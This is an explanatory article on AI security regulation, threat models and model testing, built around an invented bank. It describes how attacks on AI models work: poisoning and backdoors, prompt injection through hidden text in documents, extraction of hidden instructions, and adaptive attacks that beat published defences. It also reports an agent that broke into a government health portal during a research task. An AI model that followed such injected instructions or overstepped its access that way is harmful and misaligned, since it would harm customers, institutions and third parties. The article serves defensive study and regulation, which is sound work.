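# Information security requirements for AI systems in national regulation: threat models and certification

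## AI systems as targets of attack, and what it means to certify one

An AI system is a model together with the data, software, interfaces and infrastructure through which people use it. Like other computer systems, it attracts attackers, who may want to copy what it holds, change what it does or stop it working. Information security requirements for AI systems are binding or voluntary rules about which attacks a system must withstand, how its makers and users must protect it, and who checks that they have done so. The European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia and China have all written such rules, but they differ considerably on who must check compliance. In some cases the maker's own assessment is enough, and in others the state requires a certificate.

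*Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, distinguishes between protecting AI systems, using AI to defend other systems, and the use of AI by criminals. Security requirements for AI systems concern the first of these.

### A bank with two models

As an example, an invented bank uses two models to help it decide on consumer loans. The first is a credit-scoring model, trained on the bank's own past loans. It takes a few dozen facts about an applicant (income, existing debts, years in the current job) and estimates the probability that the applicant will fail to repay. The second is an assistant that runs on a large language model, a model trained on vast amounts of text to continue any text it receives. Customers upload payslips and bank statements, and the assistant picks out the figures that the scoring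 model needs and writes a summary for the loan officer. It can also look up customer records and send emails asking for missing papers. The bank downloaded this language model from an outside developer and fine-tuned it, which means training it a little further on the bank's own material.

The scoring model is predictive AI and the assistant is generative AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats the two classes separately because some attacks apply only to generative systems.

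Both models pass through the same chain:

1. Data collection. The bank gathers old loan files, each with a label: repaid or defaulted. The language model's developer gathers text, much of it from the web.
2. Training. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit the collected data as closely as possible.
3. Stored weights. Training leaves a file of learned numbers, the model weights. Whoever copies the file has the model.
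4. Deployment. The bank builds the model into its loan software.
5. Queries. Applications and documents go in; scores and summaries come out.
6. Connected tools. The assistant acts on other systems, here the customer database and the email server.

Much of this supply chain lies outside the bank. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, hosts a risk analysis for the Paris AI summit in which the chain depends on computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data, with different companies supplying each. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), covers the chain from design, before anyone has collected data, to the disposal of the model and its data.

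### What an attacker can damage

Security specialists traditionally classify harm by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can obtain information; the bank loses it if a stranger reads customers' payslips or copies the scoring model. Integrity means that data and systems are not improperly altered and work as intended; the bank loses it if an attacker gets a bad loan scored as a good one. Availability means that the system works when people need it; a document with a hidden instruction to carry out an endless task before answering could make the assistant unavailable.

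Vassilev and colleagues keep the three properties, though they place confidentiality under "privacy". For generative systems they add a fourth attacker aim, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the output. A "jailbreak" is an attack of this kind.

Bezombes and colleagues call this the narrow sense of AI cybersecurity. The broad sense also includes data quality, human oversight, accuracy and explainability. The two overlap in practice. Errors in the bank's files make the scoring model unreliable whether they come from careless record-keeping or from a fraudster. Only the fraud is a security incident, but the same data checks might catch the errors in either case.

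### Attacks before the system is in use

Data poisoning means tampering with an AI system's training data, or with data it retrieves while running, to change how it behaves. For example, a fraud ring might take out hundreds of small bank loans through one phone shop and repay them all on time, so that the next version of the bank's scoring model treats that shop's customers as low-risk. The ring never breaks into the bank's computers, and every loan is correctly labeled as repaid. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning because the attacker supplies the examples but someone else labels them.

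An attacker can also degrade the whole model until it is useless, though this usually shows up in the ordinary accuracy figures. More subtly, the attacker can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that applies only when a particular trigger appears in the input. In the first published backdoor attack of this type, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The finished classifier then put any image with the patch into the class the researchers had chosen.

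Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult outside the laboratory because the attacker needs some control over training, but they list a few real cases. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after Twitter users corrupted it in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails in attempts to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. Both systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them. A bank that retrains its model every year on recent loans is exposed in the same way, though more slowly. Training text from the web is also vulnerable because some datasets are just lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy a lapsed domain on the list and put new content there.

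Model poisoning is tampering with a pre-trained component that others build on. Someone could publish a capable free language model with a backdoor in it, and a bank's assistant built on that model would approve any payslip that contained a certain unusual phrase. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove such backdoors, since researchers have built some that survive both fine-tuning by the user and additional safety training.

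### Attacks on a system in use

Evasion is the alteration of an input so that the model gives a wrong output. The altered input is an adversarial example. In the classic formulation the attacker starts from a genuine input *x* and looks for the smallest change *δ* that moves the model *f* to a chosen answer *t*:

minimise ‖*δ*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

Here ‖*δ*‖₂ measures the size of the change. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how the output responds to small changes in the input, and use this to choose the most effective change. An attacker without the weights can send queries and observe the outputs (recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries), or can train a substitute model, attack that, and try the result on the real target. Some changes are impossible on a loan form, since an applicant cannot have a negative age. But a dishonest broker could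 resubmit one application with a slightly different job title, loan purpose and repayment period each time until a version passes, although the applicant's ability to repay has not changed.

Real attackers seem to make little use of mathematical methods to evade detection. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial phishing page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images. In another case, US prosecutors said a man wore wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

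Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input to make it act against its intended use. It is direct when the user types the instructions and indirect when they are in a document that the system reads. For example, a customer of the bank could add a line to a payslip telling the assistant to report double the income, in white type on a white background so that the loan officer would not notice it.

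This works because the bank's software joins its own instructions and the customer's document into a single text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the attack with a much older one, in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can now reliably prevent the older attack by passing the field to the database in a form that it can never treat as a command. Vassilev and colleagues trace both attacks to a similar mixing of data with instructions. David C accepts the likeness but denies that the remedy carries over. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and it has no internal marker that separates instructions from data. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully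 prevent prompt injection, and he advises designers to limit the damage instead.

The damage an attack can do depends on what the AI assistant is able to do. If the assistant can only write summaries, a poisoned payslip produces a false summary. If it can also search customer records and send email, the same attack might make it send one customer's records to another. David C describes the worst case as equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to those tools. He recommends a rule from a discussion among developers that a model should have no more privileges, while processing someone's text, than that person has.

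Confidentiality attacks extract training data, model parameters or hidden instructions from a model's outputs. A model tends to make smaller errors on examples it was trained on, so an attacker who already knows a good deal about a person can query a bank's scoring model, compare its error with a threshold, and infer whether that person once borrowed from the bank. Hidden instructions leak more easily. In one experiment, a small fixed set of requests, such as asking the model to repeat the conversation so far, recovered more than 60% of them for certain combinations of model and dataset. Parameters are harder to extract. Recovering a whole model exactly through queries is impossible in general, but attackers can build imitations, and researchers have recovered one layer of some commercial language models. An attacker can use even a partial copy to practise an evasion attack in private.

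### Conventional weaknesses and learned ones

The bank also still faces conventional attacks. An intruder with a stolen administrator's password can copy the weights file directly, without querying the model. Conventional cybersecurity, which protects the software, networks and hardware around a model, covers such cases. Bezombes and colleagues argue that AI is essentially software, so software security measures carry over with some guidance on how to apply them. ETSI likewise classes AI security as part of cybersecurity.

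The argument holds for theft of the file but is weaker for evasion. A programmer can usually fix a conventional flaw by replacing faulty code. In an evasion attack, the code runs as written, and the weakness lies in the learned parameters. Such systems also make errors when no one is attacking them. A scoring model cannot catch every future defaulter without also turning away some people who would have repaid, so one wrong score is very weak evidence of an attack.

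Designers of encryption can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no such proofs, that engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and that some theoretical results show limits on what common defences can achieve. Any judgement that an AI system is secure therefore depends heavily on the attacker assumed. An outsider who can only submit a loan form is a weaker opponent than an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. A threat model specifies what to protect, from whom, against which attacks and under what assumptions. Several authorities have published lists of threats from which to build one.

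### The vocabulary of approval

A law creates a duty, often in general terms. It might require the bank to make its system resistant to manipulation, for example. A standard is a document from a recognised body that sets out in more detail what to do, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. A control is a technical or organisational measure that reduces a security risk. If a standard requires checks on outside data, one control is to compare the digital fingerprint of each downloaded file with the one its publisher lists.

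Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that requirements are met. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a report from the European standards bodies, takes its definition from the international vocabulary, which allows the requirements to be either detailed or general. The level of detail matters because meeting a general requirement, such as "the developer shall consider poisoning", is weaker evidence of security than passing a named test with a threshold.

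BSI, the British standards body, notes that different parties can assess a system. In a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, the maker assesses its own system. In a second-party assessment a customer does so, and in a third-party assessment an independent body does. Certification is a third-party assessment that ends in a written assurance, the certificate. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes many of the standards involved but does not issue certificates, so an "ISO certificate" always comes from another body.

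An accreditation body assesses whether a laboratory or certification body is competent and impartial. ANSI, the American standards institute, describes a family of ISO standards that sets rules for both accreditation bodies and the organizations they assess. In 2023 Bezombes and colleagues found a lack of standards on the skills and tools that assessors of AI systems need.

Unlike certification, authorisation is a decision by a named, responsible official to accept a system's remaining risk and let it operate. The official may rely on certificates and test reports in making this decision.

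### Four things that can be approved

"Certified" means little until one knows what the certificate covers. In the bank's case there are four candidates.

| Object of approval | What the assessor examines | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's management | Whether the bank assigns responsibility for security, reviews its risks and acts on incidents | Whether the scoring model resists evasion |
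| A development process | How the developer vets training data, tracks versions and tests before release | Whether these steps produced a resistant model |
| A product | The language model or assistant software, in one stated version and configuration | What the bank connects it to |
| One installation in use | The assistant at this bank, with its documents, permissions and email access | The same software at another bank, or here after a large change |

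Of the best-known international security standards, ISO/IEC 27001 covers management systems and the Common Criteria cover products. CEN-CENELEC also list separate standards for assessors: one for bodies that certify management systems, one for bodies that certify products, processes or services, and one for testing laboratories. A body that is competent to audit a bank's security management may be unable to test the bank's AI model by attacking it.

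The gap between product and installation is especially wide for language models. A developer can test a model thoroughly without knowing that a bank will let it send email, and prompt injection does its harm through such connections. Only someone who examines the installation can judge that risk, and according to David C, some of it will remain whatever the bank does. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if the bank cannot tolerate the remaining risk. A certificate for the model cannot settle that question, so the bank has to decide.

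## How regulators define the threats to an AI system

Some regulators publish a list of attacks and leave developers and users to work out which ones apply. Others also prescribe a method for doing so, which produces a threat model for a specific system. The Bank of Russia, the central bank and financial regulator, did both in June 2026. Its *AI security in finance* (2026), a news release, advises financial firms to write their own threat models and makes each firm's deputy head for information security responsible for them. The full text, Банк России's *Методические рекомендации Банка России по обеспечению информационной безопасности*, builds on a general threat-assessment method that the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), the Russian state agency that regulates information security, issued in 2021.

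### Building a threat model

The example bank, with its credit-scoring model and document-reading assistant, can start by listing its assets, meaning anything whose loss or alteration would harm it. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the American research organisation MITRE, divides an AI system into four elements: the environment (networks, computers and storage), the software platform, the model, and the data used to train and tune it. Each risk must be addressed in at least one of these elements.

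The bank may need to keep its language model's weights secret, which is easy to miss because it downloaded the model from an outside developer. Kressel and colleagues argue that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must assume that the model now contains that information and that someone may be able to extract it. If the bank fine-tuned the public model on customers' documents, it should treat the resulting weights as confidential.

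The Bank of Russia asks firms to consider both outside and inside attackers. NIST AI 100-2, the American catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues, is more detailed because it separates what attackers can do from what they know. It lists four attacker capabilities for generative systems: control of training data, control of the model, query access, and "resource control". The last means control of documents or web pages that the system will read while running, such as the payslip a loan applicant submits.

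An attacker may know everything about a system ("white-box"), almost nothing ("black-box"), or something in between ("gray-box"). The bank should plan for a gray-box attacker. It does not publish how its assistant works, but anyone can download the underlying model, and an applicant who guesses which model it is can test hidden instructions on their own copy as often as they like. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers study the white-box case mainly to test a system against the strongest possible attacker.

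An attack path is the sequence of steps from the attacker's starting position to the asset. The Bank of Russia's first annex arranges techniques under six tactics:

1. gathering information about the system
2. getting initial access
3. introducing and running malicious software
4. keeping that access
5. collecting information and taking it out
6. gaining unauthorised access to resources, or interfering with them, in a way that does damage

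Not every attack needs all six. A thief could steal customer records without installing anything, by learning from a conference talk which model the bank uses, uploading a payslip with a hidden instruction to look up other customers, and having the assistant email the results. Writing out the steps also shows where the attack could be stopped. The Bank of Russia advises firms to reveal less about their models in code repositories, talks and articles, and the bank in this example could also stop the assistant from writing to unknown addresses.

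Likelihood is much harder to estimate, because there are few records of attacks on AI systems and attackers change their methods when defences change. Google Cloud reports that in 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models, the most capable ones, by the organised hacking groups and influence operations it tracks. It did see attempts to copy its own models through ordinary queries. These are one company's observations, and they exclude undetected attacks. There is better evidence for conventional flaws. In Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Какие уязвимости возникают из-за внедрения ИИ и как сегодня выстраивается киберзащита инфраструктуры* (2026), Kirill Levkin of the Russian IT group Softline says that attackers now exploit newly published flaws within days, while companies can take weeks or months to install the updates. He adds that open models and libraries change very quickly and often go into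 use unchecked.

The invented bank can still roughly estimate its annual loss. Suppose it receives 20,000 applications a year, one applicant in 1,000 hides an instruction to inflate their income, one attempt in five gets past both the assistant and the loan officer, and each resulting bad loan costs €8,000. That makes 20 attempts, four successes and a loss of €32,000 a year. But the bank knows only the number of applications. If a payslip template containing a working instruction spread online and one applicant in ten used it, the loss would be €3.2 million.

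The Bank of Russia lists six kinds of consequence, not all of them financial: violations of people's rights, disruption of the firm's operations, losses, damage to its reputation, disruption of other organisations' systems, and instability in the financial system. A false income figure mostly costs the bank money, whereas an assistant that emails out customer records violates other people's rights. The second attack might justify stronger protection even if it is much rarer. NIST does not recommend in its catalogue how much risk to tolerate, because that depends on how the system is used.

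Finally, the bank chooses controls. The Bank of Russia's annexes match each threat to several of 21 controls. Against hidden instructions, for example, they recommend filtering and logging inputs and outputs, monitoring the model for unusual behaviour, and penetration testing, in which testers attack the system with permission. In critical automated processes where the risk is high, a human should also be able to check and change the results.

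These measures are sensible, but none of the 21 controls limits what the model itself may do. The document recommends giving users and operating staff only the rights they need, but it does not extend this to the AI system. A bank that followed the annex in full could filter and log every payslip and still leave the assistant free to email anyone. Vassilev and colleagues mention that using several language models with different permissions can limit the damage. Kressel and colleagues say an organisation must accept, transfer or ignore the residual risk, or manage it by other means, such as insurance.

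### Four official lists

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, which is binding on high-risk systems, has the shortest of the four main threat lists, with five classes of attack or weakness. A draft standard, prEN 18282, is meant to supply the detail. NIST's catalogue is voluntary and the Bank of Russia's document is a recommendation, but FSTEC's Order 117 sets binding rules for state systems.

FSTEC's list is part of a larger database of security threats. The agency first added AI threats to the database in December 2025. The Russian news site www1.ru reports that organisations legally required to protect their information systems must use the database when they build a threat model. The AI entries cover models, training datasets, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and LoRA adapters. In RAG, software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. A LoRA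 adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a model behaves without replacing the model.

| List | What it covers | What the other three lack | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks, model flaws | "Model flaws", an open class for weaknesses of any kind | The attacker's access; prompt injection and loss of availability by name |
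| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Attacks on availability, integrity and privacy; supply-chain attacks; misuse of generative AI | A full scheme of attackers' capabilities and knowledge; misuse as a separate aim; a numbered code for each attack | Conventional attacks; failures without an attacker |
| FSTEC's AI entries (December 2025), as www1.ru reports them | Models, training data, RAG and adapters; attacks through flaws in AI frameworks, changed system prompts or agent settings, and exhausted request quotas | Adapters, agent settings and request quotas as explicit targets; a place in a general threat database | Evasion and extraction of data, at least among the reported attack routes |
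| Bank of Russia (June 2026) | Evasion, poisoned training data, disclosure of information about the model, theft of training data, changes to the model, denial of service, manipulation of behaviour, substitution of the model | Six tactics that trace an attack from first research to damage; a checklist of 21 controls arranged by life-cycle stage; substitution as its own threat | Document stores used for RAG; limits on the AI system's permissions |

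The lists are hard to compare entry by entry because they sort attacks differently. NIST sorts mainly by the attacker's aim, so prompt injection appears four times in its index for generative AI, under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. The Bank of Russia treats injection as a way of carrying out a single threat, manipulation of behaviour. FSTEC reportedly organises its entries by system component. This suits an engineer who has an inventory of components, but it provides less information about what an attacker might want from them.

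The number of entries in a threat list is a poor measure of its coverage. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, of Japan's AI Safety Institute, count 11 types of attack. Shoitov (2025), in *Безопасность искусственного интеллекта*, a presentation for Russia's digital ministry, mentions a matrix of 61 threats from the company Gazinformservice and a threat model with 70 from Sberbank, the country's largest bank. In July 2026 Sberbank published a revised model that also covers newer technologies. According to CNews' *Сбербанк открыл доступ к собственной обновленной модели угроз для систем искусственного интеллекта* (2026), it has 37 threats and 51 ways of carrying them out. Sberbank's list became shorter even though the technology became more complicated, so much of the difference probably comes from how finely each list divides the threats.

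### The bank's threats set against the lists

The next table takes seven threats to the invented bank and looks for the closest entry in each list.

| Threat | Access the attacker needs | EU AI Act | NIST | FSTEC, as reported | Bank of Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A broker varies an application until it passes | Queries through the loan form | Evasion | Black-box evasion | Models covered, but no matching route | Evasion |
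| A fraud ring repays small loans through one phone shop | Influence on training data, but not on labels | Data poisoning | Clean-label poisoning | Training data | Poisoned training data |
| A publisher hides a backdoor in the language model | Control of the model before the bank downloads it | Model poisoning | Model poisoning in the supply chain | Models and adapters | Changes to the model |
| A payslip contains hidden instructions | Control of a document that the assistant reads | Not named; perhaps evasion | Indirect prompt injection | No exact match | Manipulation of behaviour |
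| A stranger infers who once borrowed from the bank | Queries, plus facts about the person | Confidentiality attack | Membership inference | Training data covered, but no matching route | Theft of training data |
| Payslips with endless tasks stall the assistant | Control of a document that the assistant reads | Not named | Availability attack by indirect prompt injection | Exhausted quotas, if the bank rents the model | Denial of service |
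| An employee swaps the scoring model's file | Direct access to the bank's storage | Unclear | Close to model poisoning | Models | Substitution of the model |

The hidden instructions are the hardest case to classify under the EU list. A payslip containing them is arguably evasion, since it is an input designed to make the model err. But an ordinary evasion test looks for small changes that flip a classification, so it would not show whether the assistant follows instructions planted by an outsider. FSTEC's reported entry on changed system prompts comes close, but it covers tampering with the bank's own instructions, which the payslip attack leaves unchanged.

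A match in the table also doesn't mean that the recommended controls will work. All four lists cover the fraud ring in some form. The Bank of Russia's annex recommends tracing where training data came from, checking that labels are correct, and testing the finished model on separate data. But the ring's loans are real and every label is correct. Separate test data would help only if it included honest customers of other shops, or later loans on which the ring had begun to default. The annex also describes the malicious additions as fake or false examples, which doesn't fit the ring's loans.

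Similarly, encrypting inputs and outputs, which the annex lists as a control for evasion, would not stop the broker from writing a misleading application. It only stops a third party from reading or changing an application on its way to the bank. Limits on the number of queries, also in the annex, would help more.

The table omits theft of the weights with a stolen password because it is a conventional threat. NIST leaves such attacks to ordinary cybersecurity catalogues. The Bank of Russia tells firms to include threats to the infrastructure that runs the AI system, and FSTEC's database already lists them. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reports that FSTEC has added more than 23,000 vulnerabilities since the start of 2025, over 2,000 of them critical. An organisation that used only the EU or NIST list would need a second threat model for the rest of its computers.

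### Retrieval and agents

Threat lists go out of date quickly. The previous edition of NIST's catalogue focused on predictive AI and included only a preliminary survey of attacks on generative models, according to Cisco, which employed two of the 2025 edition's co-authors. The 2025 edition covers both, but it has only about half a page on agents, which are systems that use a model repeatedly to choose and carry out actions. That section describes security research on agents as still at an early stage. By September 2026, Levkin was describing companies that connect assistants to their email, customer records and accounting systems and give the assistants broad access for convenience.

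Threat lists that focus on training leave out attacks through retrieved documents. Suppose the bank's assistant can search all the documents that customers have uploaded. A payslip with hidden instructions, uploaded in March, might then affect a different customer's application in June. This attack doesn't change the training data, so it would fall outside a literal reading of "data poisoning" in Article 15(5), which concerns the training data set. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a single poisoned document in such a store was enough to achieve several of an attacker's aims.

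Attacks can also spread through agents. An email might instruct the assistant that reads it to send similar emails to everyone in the address book, and the recipients' assistants will then read those. Vassilev and colleagues compare these messages to computer worms. The invented bank's assistant can send email, so an attack on the bank could spread to other firms.

A broadly worded list of threats goes out of date more slowly than a detailed one, because a court could apply a phrase such as "model flaws" to an attack that nobody had thought of when the law was written. However, a broad list gives an assessor nothing specific to test. A detailed list is more useful for testing but needs frequent revision, and a database such as FSTEC's is easier to revise than a statute. NIST plans to update its catalogue, and the Bank of Russia recommends that firms review their threats and controls periodically.

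Regulators can also start from how people use AI. Japan's communications ministry (総務省) has a guideline that works through sample services, including an internal chatbot with retrieval. Russia's digital ministry planned something similar in 2025, with pilot projects in Tatarstan, Novosibirsk and Sakhalin. In Shoitov's flow chart, a region fills in a questionnaire about its AI system, receives a threat model and submits the system for testing, and the testers then check for new threats. Starting from use is slower than copying a list, but it is more likely to identify an unusual connection, such as the assistant's access to email.

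### When the AI system is the attacker

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the Medicare Statistics Portal, an Australian government website, and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Officials said the agent was carrying out a health research task (Health Tech World, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*). Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that the incident may also have compromised three other government systems, and that the prime minister told OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, he was disappointed by how slowly the company disclosed it.

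The portal's operators can fit this incident into an ordinary threat model, because an outsider got into files that should have been closed. The defence is much the same whether the outsider was a person or a program. The agent's side is harder to classify, because the lists mostly describe what a malicious person might do to an AI system, and the reports do not mention anyone hijacking this one. NIST's entries on agents concern hijacking by an attacker, and its misuse category requires someone to deliberately get around the owner's restrictions, so neither covers a user who asks for health research.

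The Bank of Russia's document comes closer. It lists insufficient predictability of a model's actions among the risks and disruption of other organisations' systems among the consequences, and it recommends an emergency plan that covers shutting the AI system down. But the eight threats include none of this, so a threat model based on them alone would have no entry for an agent that breaks into a third party's website on its own.

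One view is that failures without an attacker belong under safety rules. Security deals with deliberate attacks, and its methods require an attacker whose knowledge and access can be described. If every malfunction counted as a security threat, the threat model would become a list of everything that could go wrong. NIST's catalogue explicitly excludes failures without an adversary. Article 15 of the EU AI Act also separates the two, covering errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in the next.

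This is a reasonable way to divide the causes, since finding out why an agent broke into a portal is quite different from finding out how someone tricked it. It works less well for the controls, because narrow permissions, limits on which websites an agent can reach, logs and a way to stop it would reduce the damage in either case. During an incident, responders may not know whether anyone has hijacked the agent. If the safety team assumes that the security team has restricted the agent's access, and the security team considers only outside attackers, perhaps nobody will restrict it.

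Kressel and colleagues take the broader view that defending an AI system should cover accidental and unintended threats, because they can have similar consequences to deliberate ones. Security specialists already treat people this way. The Bank of Russia, for example, counts careless acts by a supplier's staff as a source of risk alongside deliberate ones. A threat model could likewise treat an agent as an insider that may exceed its authority. For the invented bank, this would add one row to the table, with the assistant itself as the source of the threat, access to the customer database and the email server, and no outside attacker.

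## What security testing of a model can and cannot show

A threat model names the attacks that a system should withstand. Someone then has to check whether it does, and for an AI model much of the evidence comes from attacking it. An assessor who examines the invented bank's scoring model and document-reading assistant could ask for five kinds of evidence:

- Benchmark attacks. Testers run a fixed collection of known attacks, such as 300 payslips with hidden instructions, and count the successes.
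- Red-teaming. People or programs play the attacker and change their approach according to how the system responds.
- Poisoning checks. Inspectors look for tampering in the training data and for hidden triggers in the finished model.
- Extraction tests. Testers try to recover training records, hidden instructions or parameters from the model's outputs.
- Mathematical guarantees. A proof shows that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer.

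A rule that merely requires "testing" leaves open the choice between these. Regulators have to make that choice when they set numerical pass marks, as China does, or write testing clauses, as in the EU's draft standard prEN 18282.

### No successes in 300 trials

Suppose the assessor runs the 300 payslips and none of them deceives the assistant. If each attempt had a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

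(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The true success rate of an attack could therefore be 1% even if every attempt in the test failed. For other numbers of trials, the upper bound on the rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

Whether 1% is good enough depends on the volume of attacks. At a million queries a day, it allows 10,000 successes a day if every query is an attack. Testers would need about three million trials without a single success to lower the bound to one success a day. For the bank, with the 20 attempts a year assumed earlier, a 1% rate means one success every five years. If a working template spread and one applicant in ten used it, there would be 20 successes a year.

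The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that real attacks resemble the test attacks. Three hundred rewordings of one trick are closer to a single trial than to 300. An attacker who has a 1% chance of success per attempt and can submit 300 different payslips has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The second assumption fails against an adaptive attacker. A benchmark estimates the average success rate over a pool of attacks, but an attacker needs only the best one. If one attack in a pool of 10,000 always works and the rest never do, a random sample of 300 will miss the working attack 97% of the time. An attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. The 1% bound does not limit that attacker's success rate, because it applies to attacks drawn at random from the pool, not to attacks chosen because they work.

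### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

An attacking program proposed some text, scored the defended model's response, kept whatever came closest to succeeding and tried again. In some versions a language model suggested the changes, and in others the researchers trained the attacking model by trial and error. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked by hand.

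Two of the defences try to keep the model's attention on the user's request, either by marking the trusted text or by repeating the request after the untrusted document. The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist known injections, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. Of four separate filters that scan text for injections, three let through more than 90% of attacks and the fourth let through 71%. Another defence relies on a hidden test that the attacker is not supposed to know about. The search succeeded against it 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

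Human attackers still did better than automated search at that point. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the humans collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust, and that testers can at most try hard to break it and fail.

The attackers' resources in these tests may have been unrealistic, since the researchers deliberately gave them plenty of computing power and did not study how much time or money a criminal would need for each attack. A defence that turns a five-minute attack into a week's work has some value to a bank, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters stop unsophisticated attackers. But the case for such a defence has to state how much time or money it adds to an attack, which a 1% success rate for old attacks does not measure.

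Tests can also miscount successful attacks. Many use another AI model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and the attack may fool that model as well. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

### Prompt injection against agents in 2026

Later experiments moved from chatbots to agents, where a hidden instruction can trigger an action. One was a public competition that the company Gray Swan AI ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). To win, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful, such as marking an urgent email as read, and in most scenarios the agent's reply to the user also had to show no sign of it.

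Attacks succeeded at least once against all 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, about 12,000 attempts broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. When the organisers reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. This repeat rate is the relevant one for an attacker who already has a working text.

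These participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The models date from 2025, and newer ones do much better. By autumn 2026, attacks saved from the competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

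In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether this meant the problem was nearly solved. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent carries out a user's task and one of its tools returns text containing an injection. In one, the agent books a tutoring session, and the injection is meant to make it record someone's blood pressure. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the model resisted the attack.

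| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The row for Gemini 4 Argon shows that a clean test can mislead. The model resisted the weaker attacker in all 100 scenarios, and the calculation above would put the upper bound on failures at about 3%. But the same model failed in 13 scenarios against a stronger attacker with the same number of attempts, and in 34 when that attacker had the full budget. In another comparison, letting the weaker attacker read Argon's reasoning reduced the model's score from 100 to 92. An assessor who reports a resistance figure therefore also needs to report who attacked, how many times, and what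 the attacker could see.

The figures probably overstate the danger to a finished product in some respects. The injected actions were harmless, so a model had no reason to refuse them as harmful, and Google had switched off the defences that normally protect its models. In a separate test with those defences on, a weaker version of the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 older scenarios, using up to 25 attempts. That test used a different attacker and different tasks, so it doesn't measure how much the defences contribute.

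Two other benchmarks produced similar results. *INFUSE* (2026) covers 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, and found that greater capability alone did not make models more resistant. Safety filters designed for chat also did poorly against instructions hidden in files and web pages. *MetaPI* (2026) converts ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests, and found that no existing defence kept the agent both useful and secure against adaptive attacks. The bank could make its assistant very safe by having it refuse most documents, so an assessor should measure how well it does its job at the same time.

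### Extraction tests

Tests for leaks of training data have a similar weakness. To check whether the scoring model reveals who once borrowed from the bank, an assessor could take 1,000 loan records from the training data and 1,000 that the bank had kept out of it, then measure how often an attack correctly identifies which group a record came from, compared with 50% for pure guessing.

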